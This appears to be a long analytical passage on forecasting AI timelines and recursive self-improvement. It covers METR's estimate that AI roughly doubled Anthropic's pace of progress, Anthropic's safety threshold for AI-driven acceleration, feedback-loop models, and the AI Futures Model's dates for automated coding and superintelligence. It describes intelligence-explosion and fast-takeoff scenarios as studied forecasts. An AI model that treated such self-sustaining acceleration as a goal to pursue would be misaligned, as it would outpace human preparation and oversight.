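A forecaster can check whether AI progress has sped up instead of estimating each part of the loop. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), calls an upward curve in benchmark results the clearest possible sign. Epoch AI believes that its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began a new and faster trend in early 2024. The public scores have since risen fairly steadily. In May 2026, Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

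The steady rise is only weak evidence against feedback. In the earlier example, where efficiency grows 3x a year and training compute 5x, an uplift of 2x makes progress 1.4 times as fast. The ECI would rise 21 points a year instead of 15. After six months the difference would be only 3 points, which is hard to see when each company releases only a few leading models a year. A faster rise also wouldn't prove that AI was the cause. The 2024 speed-up, for example, began before coding agents were in wide use.

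Todd also looks at the price of computing power. If algorithms improve quickly while the supply of chips grows slowly, each chip becomes more valuable and its price should rise. He thinks prices may be starting to rise, but growing demand from ordinary customers could also cause this.

A public index also misses the models that companies keep for their own use. METR included some of these in its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result, that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, an essay on the blog Noahpinion,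 reports METR's guess that AI was responsible for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

The result depends on which models METR counts and how it analyses them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x, and including all developers' models gives 1.4x. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that without the unreleased models, one could still see a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace.

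Even so, this is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI progress. It doesn't show that the feedback loop has passed a strength of 1, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, because a weaker loop can also speed up progress a great deal.

METR's figures also suggest that staff overestimate their productivity. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI. In the same example of 3x and 5x growth, progress at 1.9 times the old pace requires algorithms to improve only 3.2 times as fast. Part of the gap between 12 and 3.2 may exist because the 1.9x covers a whole year, while the 12x describes only the newest model. A shortage of chips could explain some of the rest.

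The change in self-reported productivity may be more informative than its level, because exaggeration by a constant factor cancels out. The 12x figure was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If the newer model was 8 ECI points ahead, reported productivity rose 9% per point. If it was only 4 points ahead, the rise was about 19% per point, above the threshold. If labour makes up a third of research, these figures would fall to about 3% and 6%.

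### Anthropic's test of a doubled pace

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company must take further safety measures, includes a test of whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model did not cross its threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration". The company still judged the test unmet when it released Opus 5.5 in September, although Mowshowitz reports that its estimate of the speed-up was by then at least 1.5x.

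After METR published its assessment, Ajeya Cotra wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. She works at METR but based her comment on reading the report and Anthropic's policy. Whether the threshold had been crossed is a close call on METR's central figures. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7x. Applying the same 80% to METR's confidence interval gives a range of 1.4x to 2.4x. METR also found that AI's contribution had grown over time, so the pace in October was probably higher than the average for the year.

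A doubled pace matters for safety whether or not it leads to further acceleration, because it gives people less time to prepare for more capable models. But the test can't distinguish a one-time jump from the start of continuing acceleration. A company could also pass the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration while its pace was only slightly above normal.

### The case that the loop is far too weak

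The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), argues that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That puts its current strength at about 0.1 to 0.2, compared with 0.56 in the original calibration. Cunningham and colleagues' formula gives nearly the same range as Naam's with a labour weight of one third and a true uplift between 2x and 4x. Disagreement about how much of research is human work is therefore enough to explain the difference between the two estimates.

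Naam expects progress to remain very fast by the standards of other technologies. According to the Noahpinion essay's summary, he doubts there will be an explosion, first because OpenAI data show that AI can automate only short pieces of research. He also expects each gain in capability to speed up research by less than the last, and further progress to require exponentially more chips and money. In September, he also argued that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's findings have since weakened that last argument, though they cover one company and outsiders can't check most of the evidence.

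In October, Naam followed up with *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, which argues that running many agents at once helps them finish many problems sooner but helps much less in solving harder ones. If so, a company can't make up for a weak loop just by running more copies of its model. Naam describes today's loop as "probably too weak" and says this conclusion should change if the data change.

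The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar view by looking at research spending. They find that AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of progress has cost more than the last. Their model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

Dwarkesh Patel argues the opposite from progress in mathematics, where models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and were solving famous open problems by 2026. He thinks AI research is similar, because a persistent system can find many improvements that people have missed. If he is right, the amount that each gain in capability adds to research effort could rise quickly, and an average over the past two years would be a poor guide to the next year. But many ideas in AI research still have to be tested by training a large model, while an AI system can check a proof without doing that.

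### A reproduction number for AI research

An epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other on average. Mikhail Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a comparable number for AI research:

reproduction number = χa / σ

Here a is how much a small gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that increase that reaches the next system after testing, integration and training, and σ is how much harder the same gain makes further progress. If a gain could raise productivity by 10%, half of that increase reaches the next system, and further progress becomes 8% harder, the number is 5/8, or about 0.6, and the effect shrinks from one system to the next. If faster testing means that 90% of the increase reaches the next system, the number is 9/8, or about 1.1, and the effect grows.

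The threshold of 1 is closely related to the condition in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, but Burtsev also includes the delay before an improvement helps with further research. If the reproduction number is 1.2 and the delay is six months, a small extra gain takes at least 1.9 years to double, however much research the company does. A company could therefore cross the threshold long before anyone noticed an acceleration.

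Fast progress doesn't prove that the number is above 1 either, because more people and chips can also speed up research. Feedback can matter even below that threshold. In one of Burtsev's illustrative scenarios, the number never reaches 1, but feedback shortens the time to artificial general intelligence from 24 years to about 21.

Measuring one company at a time may also miss feedback between companies. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own improvements and gain another 0.4 from each other's. Neither could sustain acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1.

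Burtsev has no direct estimates of how large the feedback is or how quickly research gets harder, so he chose values that illustrate different outcomes. His model is useful for deciding what to measure, but it can't yet show which side of the threshold AI research is on.

### What laboratories could publish

Much of the uncertainty comes from figures that laboratories either have already or could collect. The table lists some that Cunningham and colleagues request.

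| Unpublished figure | What it would help to estimate |
|---|---|
| Training compute of models released since 2024 | Growth of algorithmic efficiency |
| Spending on AI models used for research, over time | Growth of research effort, and its response to capability |
| Staff numbers by role and seniority | Growth of human research effort |
| Total research spending, with an index of input prices | Growth of all research inputs together |
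| Efficiency gains at several sizes of model | Whether better algorithms raise capability as much as more compute does |
| A randomised trial of more and less capable models | Response of research effort to capability |

Most uplift studies compare working with AI to working without it, but the formula needs the effect of having a better model. A company could address this gap, the largest in the calibration, with a trial that randomly gives some teams its newest model and others an older one. If each point of difference between the models produced a 15% gain, a one-point gap would be hard to study, because even METR's repeat trial of AI tools was too imprecise to detect a 15% difference reliably. Models 8 points apart would make a better test, because the gain would compound to about threefold.

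METR's assessment shows that Anthropic already has some of the data. Bot Mutiny reports that METR reviewed the company's internal figures on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It found no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop progress from speeding up further. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic removed the analysis behind that conclusion from the published version.

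Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but repeated the company's concern about speeding up other developers. That concern is a good reason to keep research methods secret, but a weaker reason to withhold annual totals and growth rates, which would show how fast a company is moving without explaining how. McCandlish said Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, covering the pace of progress and where the company stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy.

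## The AI Futures Model and the parameters that move its dates

To get a date from the strength of today's feedback loop, a forecaster also has to decide how capable AI must be to take over research, how quickly it is approaching that level, and how much it will speed up its own progress. The most detailed public attempt is the *AI Futures Model* (2025) from the AI Futures Project, a group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group's dates for the automation of coding have moved by years in both directions, mostly because it changed its assumptions.

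### AI 2027

The AI Futures Model grew out of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that describes in concrete detail how AI might reach superintelligence, with one ending in which developers slow down and another in which they race. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were later because they thought the years after 2027 were more likely in total. Co-author Eli Lifland said in a podcast interview (AXRP, *50*, 2026) that the scenario's overall timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median for a "superhuman coder" was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030.

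The scenario's takeoff forecast assumed that software research would speed up at each of four milestones, compared with people working without AI.

| Milestone | Meaning | Speed of software research |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | As productive as a company whose coders all match its best one, work 30 times as fast and have 30 copies each | 5x |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same standard, applied to all AI research | 25x |
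| Superintelligent AI researcher | Far better at AI research than the best person | 250x |
| Artificial superintelligence | Much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2,000x |

To turn milestones into dates, the forecasters guessed how long people alone would need to cross each gap, then divided by the speed-up. If people would need four years to get from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher, a constant 5x speed-up would shorten that to just under ten months. If the speed-up rose smoothly from 5x to 25x along the way, the gap would take about five months.

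The takeoff forecast also used r, the returns to research effort. Each doubling of software quality needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but a fully automated workforce is twice as productive by then. Each doubling therefore takes

b = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. The forecast used an r of 2.77 in one place and 1.56 in another, which gives a b of 0.64 or 0.78. Either value implies that progress accelerates. But the forecasters had worked out r from their own guess about how long people would need to cross the first gap, so it was not independent evidence that progress would accelerate.

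### METR's time horizon

AI 2027 and the later model both forecast when coding would be automated by extending a trend in METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. Length is measured by the time a skilled person takes, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits an S-shaped curve to each model's success rate against the logarithm of the time people took. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

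| Model | Released or evaluated | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, compared with about seven months over 2019 to 2025. Other recent estimates are close to four months. A correction in March cut some recent time horizons by up to 20%, which is at most about a third of a doubling, or a month of progress at the 89-day rate.

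A bigger problem is that METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A reliable estimate needs many tasks that a model sometimes fails, and the best models now succeed at most of the set. Suppose ten tasks take people 16 hours each and a model completes five, which puts its 50% horizon at 16 hours. If the curve relating success to task length has a plausible slope, completing seven would raise the estimate to about 43 hours. Two lucky attempts would look like six months of progress at the four-month doubling rate.

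Adding longer tasks is expensive because METR has to pay skilled people to spend days or weeks on each one. In December 2025, Kokotajlo worried that METR would have more or less given up on measuring horizons by 2027, just when forecasters would most want to know whether horizons were growing faster. He also noted that the people who set the times for METR's longer tasks tended to be more skilled. Because of how METR fits its curve, a model can get better at some tasks and end up with a shorter horizon.

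The date when AI can automate coding depends on how long its 50% horizon takes to double. If AI can automate coding once that horizon reaches one working year, or 2,000 hours, getting there from the 12 hours of February 2026 takes log₂(2,000/12), or about 7.4 doublings. Requiring three working years adds 1.6 more.

| Doubling time | One-year tasks | Three-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 22 months (December 2027) | 26 months (April 2028) |
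| 4 months | 30 months (August 2028) | 36 months (February 2029) |
| 7 months | 52 months (June 2030) | 63 months (May 2031) |

These dates are simple calculations rather than anyone's forecast. Tripling the required task length delays the milestone by 5 to 11 months, but the choice between published doubling times moves it by two and a half years or more. The required success rate also affects the date. The AI Futures Model uses the 80% horizon, which is much shorter than the 50% horizon. If it were a fifth as long, it would have to double another 2.3 times to reach the same task length, which would take nine more months at a four-month doubling time.

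### The super-exponential curve

The table assumes that every doubling takes equally long. AI 2027's timelines model also had a super-exponential version, in which each doubling takes less time than the last, even before accounting for AI's help with research. With the other parameters at their medians, this version put the superhuman coder in January 2027, compared with September 2028 for the ordinary exponential version.

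In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal attacked this part of the model in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, horizons become infinite after ten times the length of the first doubling, wherever they start. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and a target of 2,000 hours, a model that can handle 15-minute tasks today reaches the target in 34 months, and one limited to one-second tasks reaches it in 41. The date depends mainly on the assumed shape of the curve, since a 900-fold difference in present ability changes it by only seven months, compared with 44 months on an ordinary exponential.

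titotal also objected that the model had a thin empirical basis. METR had measured only a handful of models, and a forecaster could draw many curves through so few points and get very different dates.

The forecasters defend the shape on theoretical grounds. If some future AI is better than people at coding tasks of every length, its horizon is, read literally, infinite. An exponential never becomes infinite, so the trend has to bend upwards at some point. This argument is sound, but it doesn't establish when the trend will bend. The forecasters acknowledge that horizons could grow exponentially for another decade and then jump. A company could also automate its coding long before AI beats people at tasks that take a century.

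*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* also argues that people can't avoid decisions that depend on AI timelines. Someone considering law school faces a high cost now for a benefit spread over a career, and should care whether the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) before graduation is more like 10% or much higher. That is a good reason to make a forecast and to prefer plans that work under several timelines, but it is a poor defence of any particular curve, because the choice of curve determines whether the forecast is 10% or 40%.

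Kokotajlo remained uneasy about the choice. In December 2025, he calculated that switching to a plain exponential, with his other parameters unchanged, would delay his forecast for automated coding by five years, to 2034. With the faster four-month doubling time, even the exponential gave 2030. He thought the trend since 2024 might look steep because companies had greatly increased the compute they used for reinforcement learning. If so, growth should slow once reinforcement learning makes up most of their training, because they couldn't keep increasing it at the same pace.

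### Three stages in one model

The December 2025 model joins the forecast of the first milestone to the forecast of what follows. Two variables tie it together. One is effective compute. The other is research effort, which in simplified form is

research effort = experiments run × value of the average experiment

The number of experiments depends on coding labour and compute, and their value depends on research taste. More effort raises algorithmic efficiency, but each further gain needs more effort than the last.

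**Automating coding.** This stage ends at the automated coder milestone, when a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI ones. The forecaster chooses a time horizon for this milestone and uses METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute a model needs to reach it. The simulation then calculates when a company will have that much. The date comes later if growth in chips or staff slows, and sooner if AI speeds up research before then.

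**Automating research taste.** After coding is automated, people still choose research directions and interpret results. This stage ends with the superhuman AI researcher, which in the new model only has to match the research taste of the company's best researcher. AI 2027's definition also required 30-fold speed and numbers. The length of the stage depends on how much taste AI has at the start, how quickly it gains more, and how much a shortage of chips for experiments slows the company. Better coding helps less and less during this stage because the supply of chips limits how many experiments the company can run.

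**The feedback phase.** AI now does all the research. Simulations range from superintelligence within months to a fizzle in which further progress has to wait for more chips. The fastest ones usually contain what the group calls a taste-only singularity. In that case, each doubling of the research speed-up comes sooner than the last through better taste alone, with no more compute and no better coding. Leaving aside the eventual limits of intelligence, each doubling takes

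b = 2^(d/m − 1)

times as long as the one before, where d stands for how quickly ideas get harder to find and m for how quickly better taste makes research more productive. With Lifland's median values of 0.315 and 0.248, b is 1.2, so taste alone doesn't sustain acceleration. The equivalent r is 0.79, against 1.56 or more in AI 2027.

In 38% of his simulations, however, successive doublings get faster through taste alone, and in 17% they speed up at least as strongly as in AI 2027. Early dates and fast takeoffs also tend to go together, partly because the model assumes that AI systems that improve quickly at coding also improve quickly at taste. Among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a b lower than AI 2027's.

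The estimate of m combines how much more a top researcher gets from each experiment than a typical one with how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows. The forecasters based the speed of improvement on how fast AI has moved through the human range in other skills, which is at best indirect evidence. The table uses the values they published in 2026 and assumes that m is proportional to the speed of improvement and to the logarithm of the ratio between top and typical researchers. The other parameters stay at Lifland's December medians, so the last column is a rough calculation, not output from the model.

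| Forecaster | Speed of improvement in taste | Top researcher compared with a typical one | Each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7x | 121% |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4x | 107% |
| Brendan Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35x | 92% |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3 | 4x | 89% |

A difference of less than half in one hard-to-measure parameter is enough to change the outcome from fizzling to acceleration. Lifland raised his values after seeing early results from a test by P-Zero Research. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) describes the finished version, TasteVal, in which AI systems and 24 human experts designed experiments and interpreted the results on eight AI development tasks. AI scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat the experts' baseline at about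 a thirtieth of their average cost per attempt.

This is more direct evidence than progress in other skills, and it supports the higher values of m. But some tasks had only two experts, and the test doesn't cover choosing which problem to study. A forecaster who thinks that choice is the hardest part of research can accept the results and still keep a low value for m.

### What happens to data

The model has no separate variable for data. It assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms, so a shortage of human text or a breakthrough in synthetic data affects the date only if the forecaster adjusts it by hand. Lifland guesses that modelling data would make his timelines a bit longer, at least where companies can't fully rely on synthetic data.

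*Pretraining progress is mostly data* found in a small-model experiment that better text accounted for about two thirds of the gain in efficiency on a logarithmic scale. Suppose efficiency grows 3x a year and training compute 5x. If the gains from data stopped and everything else continued, effective compute would grow at 73% of its former pace on that scale. The model's median for Lifland's automated coder was late 2030, five years away at the time. At 73% of the pace, the median would move to the second half of 2032.

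That is close to an upper limit for a plain trend, because developers are unlikely to run out of every way to improve their data at once. But slower progress would also delay AI's contribution to research, adding further time. Two years is a large effect, and the model doesn't represent the assumption behind it.

### Why coding automation moved back by three to five years

With Lifland's median parameters, the December model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031. AI 2027's time-horizon model had predicted January 2027 or September 2028, depending on the shape of the curve. The AI Futures Project roughly breaks down the five-year difference between January 2027 and December 2031 as follows.

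| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| The leading company's compute and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Research needs compute for experiments as well as labour | 1 year |
| New estimates of other parameters, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |

Most of this came from changes to the modelling, not from new evidence about AI. The two-year item includes corrections to two mistakes. The old model had ignored diminishing returns, so if AI permanently doubled research output, software would permanently improve twice as fast. If efficiency grows 3x a year without AI and r is 1, software would be 27 times as good after three years without AI's help. Doubling research output would make it 729 times as good under the old assumption, but only 53 times as good with diminishing returns.

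A bug in the old model also exaggerated how much AI would help before it became a superhuman coder. In that model, a system halfway to superhuman coder in effective compute provided half of the final speed-up on a logarithmic scale, so a final speed-up of 5x would mean 2.2x at the halfway point. In the new model, most of the help arrives later. About half of that difference is due to fixing the bug, and the rest is due to a more cautious assumption.

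Uplift before full automation therefore affected the date more than any other item, even though it concerns AI systems much weaker than those the forecast is about. It was also the least reliably measured.

### Where the forecasters overrule the model

Each forecaster adjusts the model's results to allow for what it leaves out. In December 2025, Lifland moved his median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of possible mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of data. He also moved the date by which he was 90% sure there would be an automated coder from 2062 to 2085. He had made a similar adjustment for AI 2027, choosing 2030 when one version of its model gave December 2028, and was glad he had.

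He adjusted takeoff in the opposite direction, raising the chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%, because the model leaves out AI's help with designing chips, making them and expanding the economy. He raised the chance of a takeoff in under a year only from 26% to 30%, because factories take time to build.

Kokotajlo kept the model's median for timelines but widened the range. He felt that automated coding couldn't be more than five years away, but thought his intuition was more likely than the model to be wrong. Halstead, who published his first forecast in August 2026, thought the model was overconfident and lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%. He also set a minimum takeoff time of six months in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for research steps that can't be hurried.

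These adjustments are reasonable, and the group publishes them, but they make the headline dates partly a matter of expert judgement. A reader convinced by the equations has no particular reason to accept or reject the extra year and a half added for unknown mistakes.

### Revisions in 2026

The table gives each forecaster's median after adjustments. The first row is for the superhuman coder, a somewhat harder milestone than the automated coder used in the other rows.

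| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 | – |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April revision mostly to new measurements. METR's updated tests and results from new models, including Opus 4.6, showed time horizons growing faster. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thinks an automated coder needs from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him. If the doubling time stayed constant, his two changes would move a date of late 2029 to about spring 2028, slightly further than his median moved. The measurements supported the shorter doubling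 time, but the lower requirement came from a change in his opinion of what a given time horizon implies.

The August update tried to depend less on that opinion. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, called it unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They added two other ways to estimate when AI will reach that milestone, based on coding uplift and on the leading company's revenue, which had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They gave uplift the most weight. In its simplest form, the calculation assumes that the part of uplift above 1 grows exponentially:

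time remaining = D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is present uplift, U is the uplift that an automated coder would provide, and D is the time u − 1 takes to double. Kokotajlo's medians were u = 2, U = 20 and D = 5 months, which gives 21 months, or May 2028. The table changes one value at a time.

| Change | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Present uplift is 4x | September 2027 |
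| Present uplift is 1.2x | May 2029 |
| Uplift above 1 doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift above 1 doubles every 8 months | June 2029 |
| An automated coder provides 32x | September 2028 |

None of these changes moves the date by much more than a year, so the method is less sensitive than one that depends on the shape of a super-exponential curve. The growth rate is still a weak point. Anthropic staff reported an uplift of 1.25x in a survey of heavy Claude Code users and 4x in a survey about Mythos Preview seven months later, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

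All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him more confident. This agreement is some reassurance, but less than three independent measurements would give, because the same people chose the parameters and the methods share one model of how research inputs grow. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its forecasters might have unknowingly favoured their existing views.

The forecasters also differ from each other far more than the methods do. In August, Kokotajlo's 80% range for the automated coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader pointed out that new evidence hadn't brought the two closer together, and one of the forecasters agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

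The August version also predicts a slower takeoff because it now accounts for the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from better algorithms, the same delay that Ord describes. The group specified that its dates assume companies move as fast as is technically possible, so a deliberate slowdown by governments or companies would not make a forecast of 2027 wrong.

### Comparing AI 2027 with events

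The group also checks how closely events have followed the AI 2027 scenario. In April 2026, it estimated that real progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August it estimated 70% to 90%. An automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%.

Such an average can hide a shortfall in the variable that matters most. Second Thoughts, a blog on AI, noted that uplift was at only 17% of the predicted level when the overall score was 65%. The rest of the score came largely from benchmark scores and data centre construction, which can stay on schedule even if AI is not speeding up research. A reply defending the scenario said that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the scenario's prediction, which suggests that customers find the models useful. The forecasters say that the uplift score looks low partly because they later reduced their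 estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

### A pace the model considered very unlikely

The forecasts changed again in November 2026. METR's assessment implies that AI alone had raised Anthropic's pace of progress to about 1.7x. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that this is five months ahead of AI 2027. Less than three months earlier, such a pace had less than a 4% chance even under Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of the three.

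All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Lifland's previous median was about 2030, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Several simple extrapolations support a date near the end of 2027. If research taste keeps improving at its recent rate, a superhuman AI researcher would arrive by then. Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that AI leads point to late 2027, and employees' reports of their own uplift point to mid-2028. These methods aren't fully independent because they all rely on what one company has measured or reported.

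The forecasters also kept only the simulations of their model that matched METR's estimate. The median date in these simulations was February 2027, three months after the update appeared. In the typical remaining simulation, AI had already matched the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, the date moved later, because the model's fastest simulations usually speed up more than that. These results come from the extreme tail of a distribution that had just failed to predict a large change, and the forecasters' preliminary search for the cause reached no strong conclusion.

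A surprise this large could come from an error in the model or in the measurement. Suppose someone fully trusted the 4% figure, and thought METR had an 80% chance of reporting such a result if the true pace was at least 1.7x and a 10% chance if it was lower. After reading the report, they should still think there is only a 25% chance that the pace is that high. The forecasters instead became much less confident in the model. That is defensible, since METR's researchers had seen data from inside the company and the model was partly guesswork, but it relies heavily on one report.

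The report's uncertainty matters for the same reason. METR would not have been surprised by any overall acceleration between 1.3x and 3x. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, AI alone would account for a speed-up of about 1.2x to 2.6x. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15x to 1.3x this year, so the low end would hardly have surprised Greenblatt. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that outsiders cannot judge the data because of Anthropic's redactions. Mowshowitz puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and thinks people who changed their minds sharply had ignored earlier signs.

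Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* is the most direct challenge to the horizon-based forecasts. Extending METR's trend suggests that by 2027 AI will complete tasks that take people years. Naam argues from data on AI use by OpenAI and Google staff that the tasks are much shorter in practice, because real work is messier than a test with automatic scoring. At an 80% success rate, the task length inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either METR's trend or AI 2027 would predict. If he is right, the time-horizon anchor makes automated coding look closer than it is, and a forecaster would have to raise the required horizon or lengthen the doubling time.

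Naam's data and METR's barely overlap. METR found the acceleration at Anthropic, but Naam could use little Anthropic data because the company hasn't published comparable figures. Anthropic and OpenAI may be progressing at different speeds, or Anthropic's rising test scores may overstate how much more work its models can do. Anthropic results on the task-length measure that OpenAI has released would show which explanation is more likely and whether the anchor needs changing.

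## What simpler models and expert surveys show about the disagreement

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and changing the one that controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially can move its predicted date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. A much simpler model gives a date in the same range, but people asked for their own forecasts often give much later dates.

### A model with eight parameters

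The range from 2028 to 2049 comes from METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note that Thomas Kwa wrote in February 2026. He wanted a model that was easier to understand and less sensitive to time horizons, and spent about 15 hours on it. It builds on the AI Futures Model but has 8 parameters and two equations. The first describes how fast software efficiency, S, improves:

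dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so automating 99% of tasks puts 100 times as many people on each of the rest, as in Amdahl's law. The exponents α and ζ measure how much extra labour and compute help, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

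The second equation describes how much AI can do:

f = σ(v × ln(C × S / H))

C × S is effective compute, H is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v is the speed of automation. σ is an S-shaped curve that rises between 0 and 1 without reaching either, so AI never does quite all of the research.

Kwa's parameter values are educated guesses drawn from other models and asking around. He assumed that in January 2026 AI could do 25% to 50% of research tasks and efficiency was growing 5x a year. In his model, compute grows 2.6x a year and staff double each year until 2029, after which both grow more slowly. The model's median date for 99% automation is in mid-to-late 2032.

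With the middle value of each range, going from 37.5% automation to 99% requires about 2 million times as much effective compute. If effective compute kept growing at its starting pace of 13x a year, that would take 5.7 years, until autumn 2031. The model's date is about a year later because compute and staff grow more slowly after 2029 and improvements get harder to find.

The speed of automation (v) and the difficulty of finding improvements (β) affect the date most. Across Kwa's range for v, 99% automation requires between 2,000 and 2 billion times the starting amount of effective compute. If β is 0.9, near the top of its range, the date moves to 2034. It reaches 2036 if raising automation from 50% to 73% takes about 37 times as much effective compute. The weight given to labour has little effect, because both labour and compute grow quickly in the model.

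AI's own contribution to research also has little effect. With the middle values, α is about 0.21. When AI can do 99% of the tasks, each remaining task gets 62.5 times as much human labour as in January 2026, but software progress is only 2.4 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Removing this speed-up from the model would delay 99% automation by only about a year. With a fixed stock of chips, the equivalent of r for labour is α/β, or about 0.3, which is far too low for self-sustaining acceleration. A forecast of the early 2030s therefore requires compute and efficiency to keep growing quickly for most of the next seven years, but not a software intelligence explosion.

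### What the agreement between the models is worth

With Lifland's median values, the December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model predicted an automated coder in late 2030, about two years before Kwa's simpler model predicted a harder milestone. Kwa's model leaves out super-exponential time horizons and research taste, which are among the more speculative parts of the AI Futures Model. The AI Futures Model's dates therefore don't depend entirely on the curve that titotal criticised, which removes one reason to dismiss them.

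The agreement between the two models isn't evidence for the assumptions they share. Both use the same kind of equation for research, and in both, automation rises smoothly with effective compute. Kwa also chose his path for compute after 2030 to approximate the one in the AI Futures Model. If compute grew more slowly than in either model, both dates would be too early.

Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it. But much of the disagreement among forecasters is about whether progress will hit a wall. Kwa's example of a wall is compute and staff growing more slowly from about 2030, with no new designs and nothing else that laboratories can usefully spend money on.

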